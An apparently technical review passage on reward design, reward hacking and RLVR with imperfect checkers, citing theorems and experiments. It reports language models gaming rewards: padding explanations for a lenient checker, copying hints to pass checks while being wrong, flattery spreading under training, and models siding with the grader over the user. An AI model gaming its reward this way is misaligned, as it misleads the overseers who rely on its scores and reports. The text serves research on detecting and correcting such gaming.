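They tested this by letting the bird see the worm, varying how many steps ahead it could plan, and tuning a separate reward for each depth. A bird that plans zero steps ahead acts randomly under any reward. One that plans eight or more steps ahead can always see a route to the worm, so the designer's reward is already optimal for it. At depths in between, the tuned reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning did.

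In another test, the bird's sensors could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalized actions whose results the bird's model predicted poorly, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designer's reward and 0.0903 for the best policy that avoids the room. A rounded version of this reward also worked well in a second environment, where a fan blew the bird off course.

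Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents do not need a reward different from the designer's. As printed, however, the conjecture equates the best limited agent with the best unlimited one, which would mean that a good reward can make up for any limit. Their results make that doubtful. When the bird could not see the worm, the best reward they found gave 0.075 worms per step, while a planner that remembered which corridors it had checked got 0.115. The reason they offer supports only the weaker claim that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. That claim can be proved directly, because if an agent can follow any policy and already follows the best one for the designer, no reward can lead it to a better one.

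### A bonus that helps one planner and traps another

Suppose a robot can take a short path, which ends immediately with a true reward of 1, or a long path, which leads in one step to a gate and earns nothing on the way. At the gate, it can finish for a reward of 5 or wait for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the long path and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

A planner that looks one step ahead compares a reward of 1 on the short path with 0 on the long path, and takes the short path. The designer therefore adds a bonus of 2 for every step that ends at the gate. The planner now compares 1 with 2 and takes the long path. At the gate, it compares 5 for finishing with 2 for waiting, and finishes.

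Without the bonus, a planner that looks two steps ahead would have taken the long path. With the bonus, it compares 5 for finishing at once with 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 for waiting once and then finishing. It waits, and because it faces the same comparison at every step, it never finishes. A planner with an unlimited horizon also waits, because the bonus for waiting forever adds up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

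| Planner | True return without the bonus | True return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1 | 4.5 |
| Two steps ahead | 4.5 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 0 |

The original and altered rewards form a hackable pair, but this does not show which one the designer should use. The altered reward is better for the weakest planner and disastrous for the others, so a designer who upgrades the planner also has to revise the reward. In this example, a potential-shaping bonus would have been safe for all three planners, because the robot would have lost the bonus when it left the gate.

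The same reversal occurs in Marklund and colleagues' rare-goal environment with a reward that people could easily produce. When the chance of leaving the common state is 1%, the long-run values under the best policy, measured relative to the common state, are 0 for that state, 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. An agent that uses these values as rewards and looks one step ahead always moves toward the higher-valued state, which is the best policy under the true reward. An agent that fully optimizes them never leaves the intermediate state, as with the earlier proxy.

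Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of reward learning can produce exactly these numbers, up to a constant. This happens if people judge each step by the prospects it leads to, while the algorithm assumes they judge only the immediate reward. The learned reward is then ideal for a short-sighted agent and the worst possible for a far-sighted one.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to the hungry-thirsty task to see how well rewards carry over between agents. They compared thousands of rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and learning algorithms. Some rewards that did well in one setting did badly in another, and reward rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings.

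They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the task. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task. Many had rated each state and action separately, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time, as with the bonus at the gate.

### The cost of finding the reward

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term *weak mitigation* for results showing that a helpful reward exists for a limited agent. Finding such a reward can take a lot of computation, since Singh and colleagues had to simulate many agent lifetimes for each candidate. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward while the agent runs, and prove that their method converges.

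All these searches require the designer to measure fitness. They address how to get a limited agent to do something the designer can already score, which is a different problem from not being able to write down the true reward. Designers of language models usually have both problems.

### Reward design as a Stackelberg game

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward to give a language model under a KL penalty. Here the limit on the agent is the penalty, which preserves the reference policy's habits even where users dislike them. They model the choice as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes its best response. The leader chooses a reward $r$ between 0 and $B$ to maximize the user's average utility $u$, and the follower is the model:

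$$\max_{0\le r\le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[u(y)],\qquad \pi_r(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In their example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one. With $\beta=1$ and the user's utility as the reward, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the user's average utility rises to 1.69.

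Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward function gives the maximum reward $B$ to every answer with a utility above a threshold $m$ and 0 to every answer below it, where $m$ equals the average utility of the resulting policy. Raising the reward of one answer takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which raises the average utility exactly when that answer is better than the current average. Each reward should therefore be either 0 or $B$. The threshold differs between prompts, and the designer can estimate it by sampling answers from the reference policy.

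In the three-action problem, suppose the reference policy refuses 90% of requests, writes careful summaries 5% of the time and writes padded summaries 5% of the time. With $B=1$ and $\beta=1$, the threshold is 0.139, so careful and padded summaries both get a reward of 1. The true return is 0.139, compared with 0.135 when the assistant optimizes the true reward. But if the designer keeps this reward and removes the penalty, the assistant writes careful and padded summaries equally often and has a true return of 0.6, compared with 1 if it had optimized the true reward.

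The advantage under the penalty also comes entirely from moving further from the reference policy. The KL divergence is 0.073 with the threshold reward and 0.042 with the true reward. If the designer keeps the true reward and lowers $\beta$ to 0.81, the divergence is also 0.073, but the true return is higher, at 0.163. In general, exponential weighting by the true reward gives the highest true return of any policy at the same KL divergence. The threshold reward is optimal only when $\beta$ is fixed and the size of the reward is limited.

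That limit does restrict how far the policy can move. For a model that reweights whole answers, the KL divergence is at most $B/\beta$. For methods that apply the reward at every token, Wang and colleagues prove a bound of $TB/\beta$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. This bound is very loose. With $B=12$, $\beta=1$ and 128 tokens, it equals 1,536, while best-of-60,000 has a divergence of about 10.

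### The experiment

Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold, since with a sharp one, a tiny change in an answer's score can reverse its reward. They used the reward to steer the choice of each token, without changing the language models' weights. They used a learned reward model in place of the user's utility. The table shows the average reward for one steering method, ARGS, which scores candidate tokens directly with the reward model. HH-RLHF and SHP are public collections of prompts.

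| Model and prompts | No steering | Original reward | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

The same reward model steered and scored the answers, so these gains could partly reflect its errors. As an outside check, GPT-4 rated the threshold method's answers as better than or equal to those from the original reward in 67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so a method that was only equally good would also score above 50%.

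In a separate test, as the researchers strengthened the steering with an unbounded reward, the average reward rose, but GPT-4's win-or-tie rate against unsteered answers fell below 40%. Bounding the reward at 2 or 5 lowered the average reward but gave higher win-or-tie rates under strong steering. The threshold theorem cannot explain this benefit because it assumes that the leader knows the user's utility exactly, in which case a larger $B$ never hurts.

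## What the theorems say about training language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it is a policy in a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the text ends. How far the theorems apply to training such a policy depends on which of their assumptions hold.

### Which assumptions hold

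A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{5000}$ different replies of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so theorems about finite environments formally apply, but nobody can compute quantities that require a list of all states, such as the projected angle between two rewards. Text is easier than a gridworld in one respect, because the state contains everything written so far and a Markov reward can therefore express any ranking of single replies. It can't express a preference for varied replies to the same prompt, because the expected return is linear in the probabilities of the replies.

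A fixed true reward is a poor description of helpfulness, though a good one of arithmetic, because people disagree about what is helpful and change their minds. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) also assume in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the automatic checker and the mix of prompts stay fixed, though they acknowledge that developers may add tests or reorder prompts during training.

The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable applies only to sets of policies that contain an open set. Vansh Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives every allowed text a positive probability. But a model with a trillion parameters cannot set $10^{5000}$ probabilities independently. The policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional surface that contains no open set, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Its conclusion usually still holds, because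 unless the gradients of the two returns with respect to the parameters point the same way everywhere, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

The errors of a fallible pass/fail checker always depend on the true reward, as with the earlier verifier. The encouraging results about light-tailed errors therefore do not apply, which leaves mostly worst-case bounds.

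The assumption of a known reference policy fits language models unusually well. The developer has the model from before reinforcement learning and can compute the probability it gives to any text, whereas a traffic engineer has to estimate how people drive. Somebody still has to label a sample of that model's outputs to find out how well the proxy tracks the true reward on them.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

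Developers penalize KL divergence from the reference policy to stabilize training and preserve existing behaviour, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The penalty also limits how much the proxy's average error can grow, because Pinsker's inequality bounds that change just as it bounds the proxy gain. If a checker's only mistakes are false passes, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can grow by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ at a KL divergence of $K$. This is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, but at a divergence of 2 it reaches 100 points and the bound no longer rules anything out.

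KL divergence from the reference policy is also a poor guide to which proxy is more dangerous. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation over five possible outputs, not an experiment on a language model. The reference policy gives a worthless output half the time, and its average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty, where the divergence is 2.7. Another proxy overrates the common worthless output. At the weakest penalty, its divergence is only 0.5, but true reward drops to 0.09.

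### Why hackability does not forecast a run

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Training changes the policy in small steps, roughly along the proxy's gradient, and such a step lowers the true return only if the gradients of the proxy and true returns are more than 90 degrees apart. If they are one degree apart, the proxy is still hackable, but training on it would improve the true return almost as fast as training on the true reward.

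The effect of training also depends on the starting point. Moya and colleagues trained small policies on a checker that accepted some wrong answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness improved throughout the recorded run. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

The outcome of a training run also depends on which actions the policy happens to try. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that can stick with a familiar action or switch to an alternative. When 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training text showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch when switching earned more reward. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning instead made the models more likely to keep the familiar action.

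### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes an automatic check and 0 to any other. A program may pass the available tests and still fail on inputs that they omit. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker passes every correct answer, so accepted answers are either correct or *accepted errors*. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer passes and $q$ the share of accepted errors among the answers that pass. The verifier reward is $p$, the true reward is the probability of a correct answer, $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is

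$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change during training. Correctness falls when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left-hand side of the inequality is the loss from a growing share of errors, and the right-hand side is the gain from passing more often. Under exact gradient training, the verifier reward never falls, and Moya and colleagues prove that it rises whenever the inequality holds.

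Suppose 70% of answers pass, including every correct one, and 30% of the passing answers are wrong. Then 49% of all answers are correct. If the next training step raises the pass rate by 2 points and the share of passing answers that are wrong by 1 point, correctness rises by about 0.7 points. This is not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the reward and correctness both rise. If the pass rate rises by the same 2 points but the wrong share rises by 3, the step is reward hacking, because the reward rises while correctness falls by about 0.8 points.

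The simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers: a correct one, an error that the checker accepts and one that it rejects. Each has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Moya and colleagues show that the error share in this setup grows exactly when the accepted error is more common than the correct answer. Gradient training reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, an effect that the research organization Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. The table shows a run that starts with 20% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 50% rejected answers.

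| Answers that pass | Error share among them | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 78% | 65% | 27% |
| 86% | 67% | 28% |
| 99% | 81% | 19% |
| 99.95% | 95% | 5% |

The error share grows from the start, but hacking begins only after the third row. At the start, passing and being correct have a correlation of 0.5, so the checker would count as a reasonable proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

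If the run instead starts with 30% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, the pass rate follows the same curve, but correctness climbs to 95%. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell the two runs apart.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. A complete record of prompts, answers, checker verdicts and model updates looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can reliably detect accepted errors. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer of these errors without losing correct answers. The guarantee would have to hold for every notion of correctness consistent with the checker, which is a demanding standard. A monitor that also uses information about the task can rule out many of these notions and may do much better.

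A neural network's answers share parameters, so the error share can also grow when errors start in the minority. A parameter change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. Moya and colleagues call this *leakage*, and their run that started with a 30% error share declined despite its correct majority.

A KL penalty would change the result in the table. The exact optimum under the penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so correct answers and accepted errors keep their original ratio. Correctness then rises from 20% towards 40% as the penalty weakens. For the same reason, if a checker passes all correct answers, the exact optimum never lowers correctness on any prompt. This guarantee does not extend to graded rewards, and it applies only to the optimum, which training may not reach.

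### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Moya and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the check and 40% answers that failed it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on 2.2%.

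The researchers then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction lowers the probability of audited errors, but only in directions that leave the growth of the pass rate unchanged, so any probability that accepted errors lose goes to correct answers. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were. They planted the loophole and taught the model to use it, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it arises in practice.

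In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A rule allows or blocks an action based on ten features of the request, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features that mattered. The true reward is high if the model cites the relevant features and few others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, whose true reward started at 0.731, for 150 steps against several faulty checkers. Before training, they measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations.

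| Checker | Prefers the worse explanation | True reward after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any features that suffice to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Looks only at the decision | 50% | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |

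The checker in the second row never penalizes extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, its score from this checker reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, and one late explanation cited eight features where three were enough. The checker that looked only at the decision passed almost every answer. Because the training method rewards an answer only for scoring higher than others to the same prompt, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

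The audit made the type of failure fairly predictable, but not its size. In ten runs with a second implementation, the padding checker reduced true reward by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The reduction exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten runs.

Changing a model's instructions can produce the same failure without any training. In a production system that Wahi reports on, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

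### Coverage collapse and resetting the reference

Training can also go wrong when the reward is perfect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best reply, which is the earlier coverage factor if each prompt has a single best reply. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best reply at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient then raises the average reward at every step, but before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, it passes through a stage where the number of samples needed grows like $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, for some constant $c$. The researchers call this *coverage collapse*. Best-of-n on the starting model would find the best reply with a handful of samples.

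A small example shows how the decline begins. Suppose a model gives the best reply (reward 1) 10% of the time, a slightly worse one (0.9) 70% of the time and a worthless one (0) 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. Policy gradient changes each reply's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 for the best reply and 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119 for the slightly worse one. Because the slightly worse reply's score rises much more and the probabilities must sum to 1, the best reply's probability falls at first.

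A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse. It has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls back noticeably only once the best reply is already extremely rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore use a strong penalty and periodically reset its reference to the current policy. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

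$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\eta\,r(y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the optimization strength per round. The best reply then never becomes less likely, and the shortfall in reward is at most $\ln C/(\eta t)$, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. With $C=6$ and $\eta=1$, this is below 0.02 after 100 rounds. They also prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, every policy along the way gives a best reply at least half as often as the starting model, on most prompts.

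These theorems assume a single reward, and resets look less attractive if that reward is a proxy. By the formula, $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty $t$ times weaker. In the three-action problem, resetting after each round at $\beta=1$ therefore traces the earlier softmax curve, reaching $\beta=0.5$ after two rounds and $\beta=0.1$ after ten. No single round moves the policy far, but the assistant still ends up always padding. Resets are less dangerous with a pass/fail checker, because exact rounds preserve the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors. However, the theorem protects coverage of the "best" replies, and these include the accepted errors.

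### Which traits training spreads

The covariance rule given earlier for true return under softmax weighting applies to any trait of a model's outputs, and is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user, and 60% of those earn a reward, compared with 50% of the others. The covariance between flattery and reward is positive (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009), so flattery becomes more common even if nobody meant to reward it.

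*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the Price equation closely tracked how common such traits became when small language models were trained with reinforcement learning. A trait that appeared in no output could not become more common, whatever its correlation with the reward. However, a model can carry a habit from one situation to another because its parameters are shared. In one run in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the model never tried the alternative action under one rule during training, but its probability of switching to that action under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

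*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

Training favors behaviors that covary with reward, which makes it plausible that more varied environments favor reward-seeking. Suppose a trick raises the pass rate by 30 points in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while thinking about the grader raises it by 10 points everywhere. If training uses only the environment where the trick works, the trick has three times the advantage. Across ten environments, the trick's average advantage is 3 points, so training favors thinking about the grader if the two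 start out equally common. In a toy model in *Physics of RL* that allows unequal starting points, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at first.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one OpenAI model that their grader rewarded something different from what another authority, such as the user, wanted. Versions that had more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is a single attempt on a different model, so it limits how far the first result generalizes but does not refute it.

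### Which advice the theorems support

The results on checkers support collecting information that the checker does not provide. Without such information, no method can guarantee both fewer accepted errors and no loss of correct answers. Moya and colleagues' correction uses it and provably works under stated conditions. The most demanding condition is that audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, though partial audits were enough in their experiment. Labels are most useful on outputs of the current policy, for the same reason that a reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy.

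Resetting the reference is a sound way to learn a reward efficiently. But the reset penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model, so the theorem behind this advice doesn't show that the penalty protects against a bad proxy. A developer who wants both efficient learning and protection could reset the reference for training and also track the divergence from the original model, or test each round's policy on fresh labels.

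A repaired reward is still hackable, so hackability alone does not justify never optimizing a learned reward. As Wahi points out, a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, so KL bounds do not automatically justify limits on how much a prompt may change. The bounds apply only if somebody measures the change in behaviour.

If a checker must be either too strict or too lenient, Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to make it too strict. In their experiments, checkers that overrated answers did two to three times as much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking. But these experiments used small models on one kind of task, and the paper also cites a study on grade-school mathematics in which wrongly rejecting good answers did more harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. Moya and colleagues' condition can't be used to settle the question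 because it assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.
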